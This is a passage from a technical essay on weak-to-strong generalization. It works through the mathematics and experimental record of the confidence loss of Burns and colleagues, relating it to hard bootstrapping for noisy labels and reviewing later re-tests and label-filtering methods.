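If the supervisor scores 65%, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/25 = 0.6. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as if it had trained on true labels would have a PGR of 1. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

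The PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor is at 88% and the ceiling is at 90%, one point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5, and a one-point difference on a test set can easily be due to chance.

A high PGR may also overstate how well the approach would work with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that the student's pretraining text probably contained questions like those in the tests, along with human answers, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. They add that models trained on human writing may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors.

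### Two cross-entropies and one target

Let p be the student's probabilities for the two classes, y the supervisor's, and z the student's prediction after hardening, which gives one class a 1 and the other a 0. Burns and colleagues use α for the prediction weight. With w in its place, their loss is

loss = (1 − w) × cross-entropy of p with target y + w × cross-entropy of p with target z.

Writing out both terms gives

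loss = −(1 − w) Σ y_c log p_c − w Σ z_c log p_c.

Both sums contain the same logarithms, so one can collect the factors in front of them:

loss = −Σ [(1 − w) y_c + w z_c] log p_c

This is the formula for hard bootstrapping. The code for OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) computes the loss in this form, blending the weak labels with the hardened predictions and then taking one cross-entropy. It treats the hardened predictions as constants, so the gradient is again the prediction minus the target.

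The closest match among Reed and colleagues' formulas is the one for finding people in photographs, because each box location there is also a yes-or-no task. If p, y and z now stand for the values of the "yes" class only, both losses are

−[(1 − w) y + w z] log p − [(1 − w)(1 − y) + w (1 − z)] log(1 − p).

For Reed and colleagues, y is 0 or 1, and z is 1 if p is above 0.5. For Burns and colleagues, y can be anything from 0 to 1, and z is 1 if p is above a threshold t that they recompute for every batch. The table also lists differences in how the two groups used the loss.

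| | Reed and colleagues, hard loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Given label | One class | The supervisor's probability for each class |
| Hardened prediction | Most likely class | "Yes" for the half of the batch with the highest probabilities |
| Prediction weight w | 0.2 on the digits | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the others |
| Schedule | Fixed | Rises from 0 over the first 20% of training |
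| Starting point | Network trained on the same noisy labels | Language model pretrained on text |

The last row may matter most. Reed and colleagues' digit network learned everything it knew about digits from the labels it was meant to correct. A pretrained language model also has knowledge from pretraining, so its disagreement with a label is better evidence that the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor doesn't have to teach the student anything new and only has to bring out what the student already knows.

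Unlike Arazo and colleagues, Burns and colleagues give every example the same weight at any given point in training. Their loss therefore belongs with the original fixed-weight method rather than with dynamic bootstrapping.

### How large the weight must be

Suppose a dataset pairs the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" with the answer "carbon dioxide". The supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.9. If the student's prediction hardens to 1, the target for "correct" is

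(1 − w) × 0.1 + w × 1,

which is 0.28 at w = 0.2, 0.55 at w = 0.5 and 0.775 at w = 0.75.

We assume for now that the threshold is 0.5 and that training can set this example's probability freely. At w = 0.2, training pulls the student's probability down towards 0.28. Once it falls below 0.5, the hardened prediction changes to 0 and the target drops to 0.08. The student then ends up slightly more certain of the wrong answer than the supervisor was. At the two larger weights, the target stays above 0.5 and the student keeps predicting that the answer is correct.

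The table shows the target for "correct" in all four combinations of a student's answer and a supervisor's probability.

| Student's answer | Supervisor's probability of "correct" | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| Incorrect | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Incorrect | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

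In the two middle rows, where the models disagree, the target favours the supervisor's answer at w = 0.2 and the student's at the larger weights. The switch happens at w = 0.44. With one-hot labels it would happen at 0.5, as in the earlier calculation for hard bootstrapping, so soft labels slightly reduce the weight needed to favour the student's answer. The less certain the supervisor is, the smaller that weight becomes. A weight of 0.2 is enough if the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability above 0.375.

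At w = 0.5 or 0.75, an isolated disagreement between the student and the label can therefore persist, whether the student is right or wrong. At w = 0.75, the class the student favours gets at least three quarters of the target, whatever the label.

This places a lot of trust in the student. Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so about one in ten examples with a label of 0.1 is correct. A student that overrides such labels has to be very selective to improve on them. But hardening discards the student's confidence, so a probability of 0.55 produces the same target as one of 0.99.

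### The warm-up

Burns and colleagues increase w linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. Reed and colleagues had proposed a weight that changes over time but had not tried one. w reaches the critical value of 0.44 after about 12% of training if its maximum is 0.75, and after about 18% if its maximum is 0.5. Until then, training on the photosynthesis example pushes the student towards the supervisor's wrong answer.

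The student still needs this period. Before fine-tuning, it has not learned which task to perform, and its first predictions may have little to do with whether an answer is correct. Training on hardened versions of those predictions at full weight would reinforce an arbitrary division of the examples.

The warm-up is very short compared with those for image classifiers, because pretraining has already given the student useful features. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs, so w reaches its maximum 40% of the way through the first epoch, before the student has seen most of the weak labels. Arazo and colleagues trained on the given labels for 30 epochs before correcting any of them.

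The released code uses a different schedule. The maximum weight is 0.5, and the warm-up is meant to take the first 10% of training. During the warm-up, however, the code multiplies 0.5 by the completed fraction of the whole training run rather than of the warm-up, so the weight climbs only to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. OpenAI warns that the code is not well tested and does not exactly match the paper's settings. Knowing which schedule was used matters when comparing results, because a student trained with this code gets almost no help from its own predictions before the jump.

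Burns and colleagues also used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. This partly works against the loss, because it favours the point where the student agrees most with its supervisor, while the loss is meant to let the student disagree.

### The half-batch threshold

Burns and colleagues choose the threshold t so that exactly half of the student's probabilities in the batch lie above it, instead of using a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Suppose a batch has four examples with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "correct". A cutoff of 0.5 would harden all four to 1. The half-batch rule puts the threshold between 0.7 and 0.8, so the first two become 1 and the other two become 0.

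The next table adds invented weak labels and shows the targets at w = 0.5.

| Student | Supervisor | Target, cutoff of 0.5 | Target, half-batch threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average: 0.75 | Average: 0.50 | Average: 0.75 | Average: 0.50 |

With the fixed cutoff, the student can go on calling every answer correct, because the average target equals its own average prediction. With the half-batch threshold, the average target is

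(1 − w) × (average weak label) + w × 1/2,

which is one half here. A student that gives every answer a high probability therefore cannot satisfy its targets, and training pushes the lower half of the batch down.

The threshold therefore serves the same purpose as Tanaka and colleagues' class-prior term, which is to keep the predictions from collapsing into one class. This protection matters more as w grows, since at 0.75 the student's own predictions carry most of the weight in every target. The threshold builds the expected class proportions into the targets, so it doesn't add a term to the loss that must be weighted, as the class prior does.

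The rule relies more on the student's ranking of the examples than on its probabilities. If fine-tuning has made the student predict "correct" too often, but it still ranks right answers above wrong ones, a threshold of 0.75 removes the bias that a threshold of 0.5 would leave.

The rule can also produce targets that contradict both models' predictions. In the third row, the student and the supervisor both give "correct" a probability above 0.5, but the target is 0.30 because two other examples in the batch rank higher. If all four answers are correct, the rule necessarily gives two of them wrong targets.

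Such errors are unavoidable because a random batch rarely contains exactly as many correct answers as incorrect ones. In the batches of 32 that Burns and colleagues used, the number of correct answers differs from 16 by 2.2 on average if the dataset is balanced, so even a student that ranked every example perfectly would have about 7% of its predictions hardened to the wrong class. With batches of eight, the share would be about 14%. These errors mostly affect examples near the middle of the ranking, and they partly cancel out over training because an example's rank depends on which others share its batch.

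The weak labels still have some influence because they affect how the student ranks the answers. In the earlier table, at w = 0.75, the target is 0.975 for an answer that both models classify as correct and 0.775 for one that only the student classifies as correct. Examples on which the models disagree therefore tend to be closer to the threshold. If the student classifies 18 of 32 answers as correct and the threshold keeps only 16, the two relabeled as incorrect will probably be answers that the supervisor also labeled incorrect.

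Burns and colleagues report that the balancing had little effect for most datasets and pairs of models but made a significant difference in a few settings, which they do not name. The student's predictions may usually be balanced already, because the weak labels teach it roughly the right proportions during the warm-up.

### Why the threshold needs few classes

One half is the right proportion only because Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets. For other datasets, they recommend computing the proportions from the supervisor's predictions. The released code does this for each batch. If the weak labels give "correct" an average probability of 0.3, the code hardens the top 30% of the student's predictions to "correct".

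Matching the share of "correct" predictions to the average weak label carries over any general bias of the supervisor. Suppose half of the answers are correct but the weak labels average 0.6. The code then hardens 60% of the predictions to "correct", so even a student that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would have 10% of its predictions hardened to the wrong class. Tanaka and colleagues took the same risk when they used the class proportions of the noisy labels on Clothing1M.

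A single threshold is not enough for more than two classes. With four equally common classes, each class should receive eight of the 32 examples. But one example may be among the top eight for two classes, and another may be among the top eight for none, so assigning them requires another rule. Burns and colleagues do not give one, and they call their mechanism practical only for classification with a small number of classes.

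The batch also becomes too small to represent the class proportions. With 32 equally common classes, a random batch of 32 examples is missing about 36% of the classes, but a balanced rule would still assign one example to each class. The average prediction in Tanaka and colleagues' prior term has the same weakness.

The rule is even harder to apply to text generation, because a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands and the right proportions depend on the sentence. Even the chess puzzles in the same paper do not suit the rule, because the model writes out a move and each position has its own legal moves.

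The threshold is computed from the predictions for a whole batch, but large models often process a batch a few examples at a time to save memory, so the program may not have all the predictions when it needs the threshold. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, processed one example at a time, so it set the threshold to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. Some of those predictions come from slightly older parameters, but the median should change little over so few steps.

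### Alternatives that Burns and colleagues tried

Two simpler losses reward the student for moving its probability away from 0.5, without converting its predictions to hard labels. One uses the squared distance from 0.5 and the other uses the entropy. The entropy version is soft bootstrapping, apart from the scale of the two terms, as EleutherAI also notes. Minimising the expression printed in the paper, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), would push the probability towards 0.5, so the sign is worth checking before implementing it.

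Burns and colleagues found both losses helpful in early experiments with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's fixed internal features. When they fine-tuned the whole model, these losses generally did worse than the hardened version. They also got negative results with these losses when one class was much more common than the other, or when they left out the rebalancing.

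A third alternative, the product loss, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to one. For "correct" the target is

p y / (p y + (1 − p)(1 − y)).

When the classes are equally common, this is how Bayes' rule combines two independent predictions. In the photosynthesis example, the student's 0.9 and the supervisor's 0.1 cancel out, giving a target of 0.5. If the student is less confident, at 0.6, the target falls to 0.14. Unlike hardening, the product loss therefore takes account of how confident each model is.

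However, it always pushes the student away from an answer that the label contradicts. Whenever y is below one half, the target is lower than p, and because Burns and colleagues treat the target as a constant, each training step on that example lowers p. The steps are smaller than with ordinary cross-entropy, and at p = 0.9 the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.8. The confidence loss at w = 0.75, by contrast, stops lowering p at 0.775.

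This may be why the product loss improved on ordinary training in preliminary experiments with two text datasets but performed poorly compared with the confidence loss. The product loss has the advantage of not needing other examples from the batch, and Burns and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be adapted to text generation.

### Whether Burns and colleagues reinvented hard bootstrapping

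Burns and colleagues did not reinvent the loss, because they knew about the earlier versions. In their appendix, they write it in its single-target form, call it a "self-bootstrapping loss" and relate it to the work of Reed and colleagues and of Arazo and colleagues on label noise. They also mention self-training and entropy minimisation.

In the main text, however, Burns and colleagues introduce the confidence loss as closely related to entropy minimisation and cite only Grandvalet and Bengio. In their review of related work, they mention bootstrapping in a list of common methods for noisy labels, citing Reed and colleagues together with the papers on co-teaching and DivideMix, but they don't say that the confidence loss is a method of this kind. When they discuss the loss later in the review, they again cite Grandvalet and Bengio.

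The connection is harder to notice because the body of the paper uses "bootstrapping" only in the AI alignment sense of a chain of ever larger models. Burns and colleagues report that this kind of bootstrapping helped on chess puzzles and that the confidence loss helped on text. A reader who stops before the appendix would conclude that they did not use bootstrapping for their main results on text, although the confidence loss is bootstrapping in the older sense of the word.

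Entropy minimisation is also a less exact comparison than hard bootstrapping, which matches the loss exactly apart from the threshold. In the batch of four, an entropy term would raise the third probability from 0.7, whereas the loss lowers it because of its half-batch threshold.

Burns and colleagues describe the threshold as a prior over the labels but cite no earlier work for the idea. They do cite Arazo and colleagues' paper, which contains a term with the same purpose. That term comes from a paper by Tanaka and colleagues, which Burns and colleagues do not cite. The threshold imposes the prior in a different way, by ranking the predictions within a batch, so it may well be an independent solution to a known problem.

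Later authors could easily mistake the loss for a new one. EleutherAI describes it as averaging the supervisor's labels with the student's hardened predictions, which is exactly hard bootstrapping, but credits only Burns and colleagues. *Vision Superalignment* (2024) brought the approach back to image classifiers, included noisy labels in its tests, and proposed an adaptive version of the confidence scheme.

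It is therefore fairer to say that Burns and colleagues adapted a known loss than that they reinvented it. They raised its weight, added a schedule and a balanced threshold, and applied it to a problem in which the annotator is a weaker model. They acknowledged the source, but where many readers would miss it, and those readers would also miss nine years of experiments on when such a loss fails.

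## What the confidence loss achieved in experiments

The confidence loss worked best when the two models differed most in size. On the 22 text datasets that Burns and colleagues tested, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling model 90%, this would raise the student's score from about 67.5% to nearly 84%. The gains were much smaller in later tests on smaller models.

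### The results on 22 text datasets

Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training, which uses ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels. The confidence loss did better once the student had far more pretraining compute than its supervisor, and large students trained with it recovered nearly the whole gap on many datasets.

Despite the median result, the loss helped little or did harm on some datasets, for instance where the two models were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models scored lower than smaller ones even after training on true labels. The loss gives more weight to a large student's own predictions, which are probably unreliable on those datasets.

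Burns and colleagues tuned their settings only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets, so the result for the largest model is a reasonably fair test. But the largest students had a higher prediction weight than the others, so part of the improvement with size may come from the weight. For confidentiality, the paper's plots number the datasets instead of naming them, so outsiders cannot check which kinds of question the loss helps with.

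A student can also learn from a few weakly labelled examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. On seven datasets, the largest students did about as well with five such examples as with plain fine-tuning, or better, so much of their knowledge was easy to elicit. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

### Copying fewer of the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the task without learning the supervisor's mistakes. To check this, they measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and e the share of its errors that the student repeats. On a yes-or-no task, a student that departs from an error is right, so

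agreement = s a + (1 − s) e

student accuracy = s a + (1 − s)(1 − e).

The table uses invented values, with s = 0.65 and a = 0.95.

| Share of errors repeated (e) | Agreement | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| 0.4 | 75.8% | 82.8% |

A perfect student would agree with this supervisor only on the 65% of questions that the supervisor gets right. Under plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student copies some of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly by lowering e.

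In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives (1 − s)(1 − 2e), so this happens exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students repeated fewer label errors than smaller ones even under plain training, although they have more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model from limited data. This may also explain why the confidence loss suits large students. The loss can only preserve disagreements with the labels that remain when w becomes large, and a large student has more correct ones left by then.

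The second piece of evidence comes from comparing two ways to choose when to stop training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping at the best point according to true labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than stopping according to weak labels. The confidence loss reduced this difference to about 5 points. True labels wouldn't be available in practice, but the smaller difference means that the supervisor's errors harmed the student less as training went on. The remaining 5 points may be partly an artefact, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

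### Other losses and regularisers

The entropy loss, the squared-distance loss and the product loss all did less well than the hardened version. Burns and colleagues also tried generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for noisy labels. For a one-hot label it is

loss = (1 − p_given^q) / q,

where p_given is the probability on the given label and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p_given, half the mean absolute error. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p_given^q, so labels that the model finds unlikely have less influence.

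In the photosynthesis example, the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer a probability of 0.1. At q = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.1^0.7 = 0.20, so a training step still pushes the student towards that answer, but only a fifth as hard as usual. With random noise this matters little, because correct labels on similar examples outweigh the few wrong ones. A weak supervisor tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, so there may be no correct labels to outweigh it. Burns and colleagues found no improvement over cross-entropy.

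Several methods that help image classifiers also failed to help here. ELR+ gained accuracy by averaging a network's parameters over training, but averaging the student's parameters brought no improvement. MixMatch relies on a network giving the same answer for altered copies of a picture. The nearest equivalent for text, having the student rephrase each question and penalising it for answering the two versions differently, did not help on the datasets tried. Stronger weight decay, dropout and restricting fine-tuning to small, low-rank changes in the parameters did not help either.

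Adding random errors to the weak labels made students slower to copy the supervisor early in training, but the students ended up no better. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they provide little evidence against any single method.

### Random errors and errors the student can imitate

To test whether the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose errors they could control. They ran a mid-sized language model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and stored its internal features. The strong student was a linear classifier that used all the features. Each weak supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k features, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the others. The supervisors trained on 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 examples for the student.

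The same student learned from three kinds of label:

- With the supervisor's own labels, it hardly improved on the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.
- With true labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, it became much more accurate than its labels.
- With the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, plus random flips, it ended up close to that supervisor's accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the others.

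Plain cross-entropy explains all three results. Suppose 35% of the labels are wrong and the student has unlimited data. If the errors are random, questions of every type have the correct label 65% of the time, so the student that fits the labels best answers every question correctly and has a PGR of 1. If the same share of errors comes from a supervisor that the student can imitate, the student that fits the labels best is a copy of the supervisor and has a PGR of 0.

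Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models on sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. In four of the sets, they flipped the labels of a particular group of questions: the longest, the shortest, those the ceiling model was least sure about, and those it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than a weak model's errors, while with random flips they often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's errors, students often improved at first and later began to copy the errors, and the confidence loss reduced this late copying.

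In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made it trivial for the student to copy the supervisor. They added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, followed by a request for the student's opinion.

| Questions | Plain training, average PGR | Confidence loss, average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| With the supervisor's answer added | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

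The paper notes that the loss still helped on several datasets, but its average effect of 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, is indistinguishable from zero. A likely reason is the warm-up. The student can learn to repeat the added sentence within a few batches, so its predictions already match the supervisor's by the time w is large. The two parts of the target then agree, and the loss reinforces the copying.

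The test matters because future models may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's.

The results also limit what we can infer about weak labels from the image benchmarks. Most of the methods in the earlier sections made their largest gains on symmetric noise, where the main danger is that a network memorises individual labels over hundreds of epochs. A language model fine-tuned for two epochs has little time to memorise labels, but it can still learn a consistent error, as Tanaka and colleagues' network did when another network had produced the labels. A method that gains 60 points at 80% symmetric noise may therefore gain nothing on a weak model's labels, and researchers have to test it on those labels separately.

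### EleutherAI's re-test with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the original 22 text datasets and three more. Every model was almost perfect on four of these, so EleutherAI compared the losses on the other 21. It trained the students for three epochs with w = 0.5 and used the weak labels to decide when to stop.

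With the confidence loss, the student had a positive PGR on all 21 datasets and beat plain training on 16 of them. One-sided tests comparing it with plain training gave p = .135 (paired t-test) and p = .079 (Wilcoxon). Neither result reaches the usual threshold of .05, so EleutherAI calls the evidence for a benefit weak.

The win count looks more favorable than the p-values. If the confidence loss made no difference, the probability of it winning on 16 or more of 21 datasets would be only 1.3%. This sign test, which is not in the post, ignores the size of each difference, while the other two tests take it into account. Most likely, the loss usually helped a little, but some of the drops on the five datasets where it did worse were large compared with its gains. The sign test also treats the datasets as independent, although two of them are versions of SciQ with and without supporting text.

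EleutherAI scored models by ROC AUC, which may have hidden one benefit of the confidence loss. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it depends only on how the answers are ranked. If a student labeled too many answers as correct and the balanced threshold corrected this, its accuracy would rise but its ROC AUC could stay the same.

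EleutherAI compared two other losses with cross-entropy. The first was the entropy version. The second, the confidence-window loss, trains only on examples where the student is unsure. It leaves out an example if

|p − 0.5| > t,

where p is the student's probability and t is the median confidence of the weak labels. If t is 0.3, a student probability of 0.9 for "carbon dioxide" takes the example out of training, and the wrong label cannot lower it. A similar rule had done almost as well as hard bootstrapping in Reed and colleagues' object detection experiments. Here neither alternative was convincingly better than cross-entropy, and only the confidence loss showed signs of a consistent benefit.

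The small gap in size between the student and supervisor may explain the weak result. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. On that basis, its student is 16 times as large as the supervisor and used about 256 times the compute, a difference of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The models of Burns and colleagues spanned seven orders of magnitude, and their loss also had little effect for pairs as close as EleutherAI's. The re-test therefore agrees with the original results for similar pairs but cannot confirm the large gain.

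### A smaller weight and reversed losses

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the loss on a task closer to the training of AI assistants. Each example was a request with two replies, and the model had to predict which reply a labeller had judged less harmful. The models were the four sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, each trained for one epoch on 4,000 weakly labelled examples in batches of 16. Over three runs with different random seeds, adding the confidence term with w = 0.2 led to a modest improvement. The results with and without the term are in separate plots, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

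Yao and colleagues chose the low weight because they expected the term to be unstable in small batches. But at w = 0.2, as calculated in the previous section, the loss can favour the student's answer over the supervisor's only when the supervisor is nearly undecided, so it cannot correct the supervisor's confident mistakes.

The half-batch threshold would also work badly on these data. The paper lists the preferred reply first in every pair, so the correct output is always above 0.5, and a rule that hardened half of each batch to 0 would mislabel that half. The paper's description of the loss includes a threshold but not how to set it.

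The paper's main proposal is to exchange the label and the prediction in the loss, as PENCIL does. For a student probability p and a weak label y, both for the same class, the gradients for the student's score are

ordinary cross-entropy: p − y

reversed KL divergence: p(1 − p) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(y/(1 − y))]

reversed cross-entropy: p(1 − p) × log((1 − y)/y).

The table shows them for a weak label of 0.1. A larger number means a stronger push towards the supervisor's answer.

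| Student's probability | Cross-entropy | Reversed KL | Reversed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy produces its largest gradients where the student most confidently disagrees with the label, while the reversed losses produce almost none there. The reversed losses therefore have some of the effect of a confidence loss without converting the student's predictions to hard labels or needing a batch threshold. For an isolated example, they protect the student's answer only temporarily, because no gradient in the table ever pushes toward that answer.

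With GPT-2 models on two datasets, reversed KL did better than ordinary KL in all 12 settings, and reversed cross-entropy matched or beat the ordinary form in 10. The advantage was smaller with Pythia models, where the reversed losses did better in 7 of 12 settings. The confidence term consistently worked better with reversed cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy. For these small models, reversing the loss seems to have mattered at least as much as adding the confidence term.

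### Image and video models

Burns and colleagues also ran an image experiment, but without the confidence loss. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled ImageNet pictures, and the students were linear classifiers on features from DINO, a self-supervised network. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the pictures. A student on the smaller DINO network reached 60.7%, compared with a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 58%), and one on the larger network reached 64.2%, compared with a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 42%). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the half-batch threshold would have needed changes to work.

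For image models, *Vision Superalignment* proposed an adaptive version of the loss that adjusts the balance between the supervisor's label and the student's prediction instead of fixing it in advance. Arazo and colleagues had made a similar change to Reed and colleagues' loss five years earlier.

A student model can outperform its weak supervisors without the confidence loss. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rate videos, using ratings by five existing programs as weak labels. They mention confidence-based losses as a way to avoid fitting noisy labels, but used standard cross-entropy in their first experiments. With 27,000 videos, the student was about as good as its supervisors on familiar types of video and 6% better on average on unfamiliar types. Cao and colleagues then improved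 on this by combining several supervisors and repeating the training with the student as the new supervisor. These experiments don't show whether the confidence loss would have helped.

### Possible reasons for the mixed record

| | Burns and colleagues | EleutherAI | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest student | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 XL |
| Prediction weight w | 0.75 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
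| Threshold | Half of each batch of 32 | Median of the last 32 predictions | Not specified |
| Effect of the loss | Large for the widest gaps, slightly negative for small students | Better on 16 of 21 datasets, not significant | Modest gain |

The gap between the models is the best-supported explanation for when the confidence loss helps. Burns and colleagues varied the gap within one family of models, and the benefit grew as the gap widened. But their largest students also had a higher weight on the confidence term, and no reported run gave those students the lower weight of 0.5. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the weight. It is also unclear whether the gap matters or only the student's size.

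A low weight could explain Yao and colleagues' small gain, because at 0.2 the loss can rarely override the supervisor's label. It explains EleutherAI's result less convincingly, since at 0.5 the target already favours the student's answer in any isolated disagreement. None of the three studies compared several weights while holding everything else constant, although Wu and colleagues had shown on CIFAR-10 that bootstrapping losses work well only at particular weights.

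Class balance is the only one of these explanations that anyone has tested by removing it. The balanced threshold mattered in only a few of the settings that Burns and colleagues tried, so class balance can explain some failures on particular datasets but probably not the overall pattern.

The student's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, remains untested as an explanation. An overconfident student would be a problem because the loss hardens its predictions, turning guesses into certain labels. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) report a related failure in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*. They used a trained student to relabel the training data, then trained a second copy on the new labels, and the second copy answered fewer questions correctly than the first. They call this self-bootstrapping and blame overconfidence.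 But their procedure replaces the weak labels completely, whereas the confidence loss keeps them in the target. They also inferred the overconfidence from questions that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong, which shows that the student makes errors of its own but not how confident it was.

A simpler condition may matter more than calibration. The following calculation is not in any of these papers. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the questions and the student is right in a share r of those cases, then

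student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = d (2r − 1).

Favouring the student in every disagreement improves the targets only if r is above 1/2, that is, if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. In the setup of Burns and colleagues, the student must reach this point early, because w passes the critical value after 12% to 18% of training. A very large student probably does, but one not much larger than its supervisor may not. The loss would then preserve that student's early mistakes, which fits the slightly negative results for small students.

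A practitioner could check the condition by comparing the two models' accuracy on a few hundred verified labels at the end of the warm-up. With 400 questions and accuracies around 70%, each measurement has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the check can detect only a clear lead. The weak labels cannot be used for this comparison, because the supervisor always scores 100% on its own labels. EleutherAI likewise concludes from the variation between datasets that developers need a more reliable source of labels to verify that a student has learned the right thing.

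## Filtering and relabelling the labels of a weak model

Methods that select or rewrite labels far outperformed fixed-weight bootstrapping on images, but the evidence that they help in weak-to-strong training is mixed so far. The best results there come from filters that use information beyond the weak labels.

### Co-teaching and DivideMix on weak labels

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of co-teaching or DivideMix in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues list neither among the methods they tried. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies co-teaching to boxes that a vision-language model drew as training labels for an object detector, but this is not a case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) studies weak supervision of a strong student, but it combines several supervisors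 with different specialisations instead of training two students.

Small-loss selection may also work badly here, because a low loss means only that the student can predict the label, and a student can predict a supervisor's consistent mistakes as easily as its correct labels. Suppose a weak supervisor tends to accept any answer that contains a technical term, and that it labels 90 of 100 false answers with such a term "correct" and 10 "incorrect". A student fitted to these labels gives each of the answers a probability of 0.9 for "correct". The 90 wrong labels then have a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11 and the 10 right ones have a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30, so small-loss selection would keep the wrong labels and discard the right ones.

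The loss may be more useful early in fine-tuning, when the student's predictions still depend more on pretraining than on the supervisor's mistakes. But that period is short. Co-teaching takes ten epochs to reach its final selection rate, while Burns and colleagues' largest students often began to copy errors within the first epoch. A second student would probably add little protection, because two copies of the same pretrained model are likely to learn the same false rule.

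### Keeping the supervisor's most confident labels

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues filtered examples by the supervisor's confidence instead of the student's loss. From each class, they kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. On both text and chess puzzles, this helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

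If the supervisor is well calibrated, as it typically was here, its average confidence in its answers is close to its accuracy, so a practitioner can estimate which case applies without true labels.

A drawback of confidence filtering is that it keeps fewer and easier examples. Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of easy examples by using true labels and training sets of equal size. They rated each text example by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then varied the maximum difficulty allowed in the training set. Test accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples. In chess, models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning.

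*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on medical images labelled by a vision-language model. Its filter kept about 51% of the images and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Per 1,000 images, it removed about 190 wrong labels and 300 correct ones. When the training set also included 20 or fewer true labels, filtering lowered the final classifier's ROC AUC by 0.005 to 0.007. With 50 or more, filtering raised it by 0.01 to 0.03. According to the paper, the classifier mainly needs more data when true labels are few, but the weak labels' consistent errors become the main problem when there are more.

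### EleutherAI's probes and retraining

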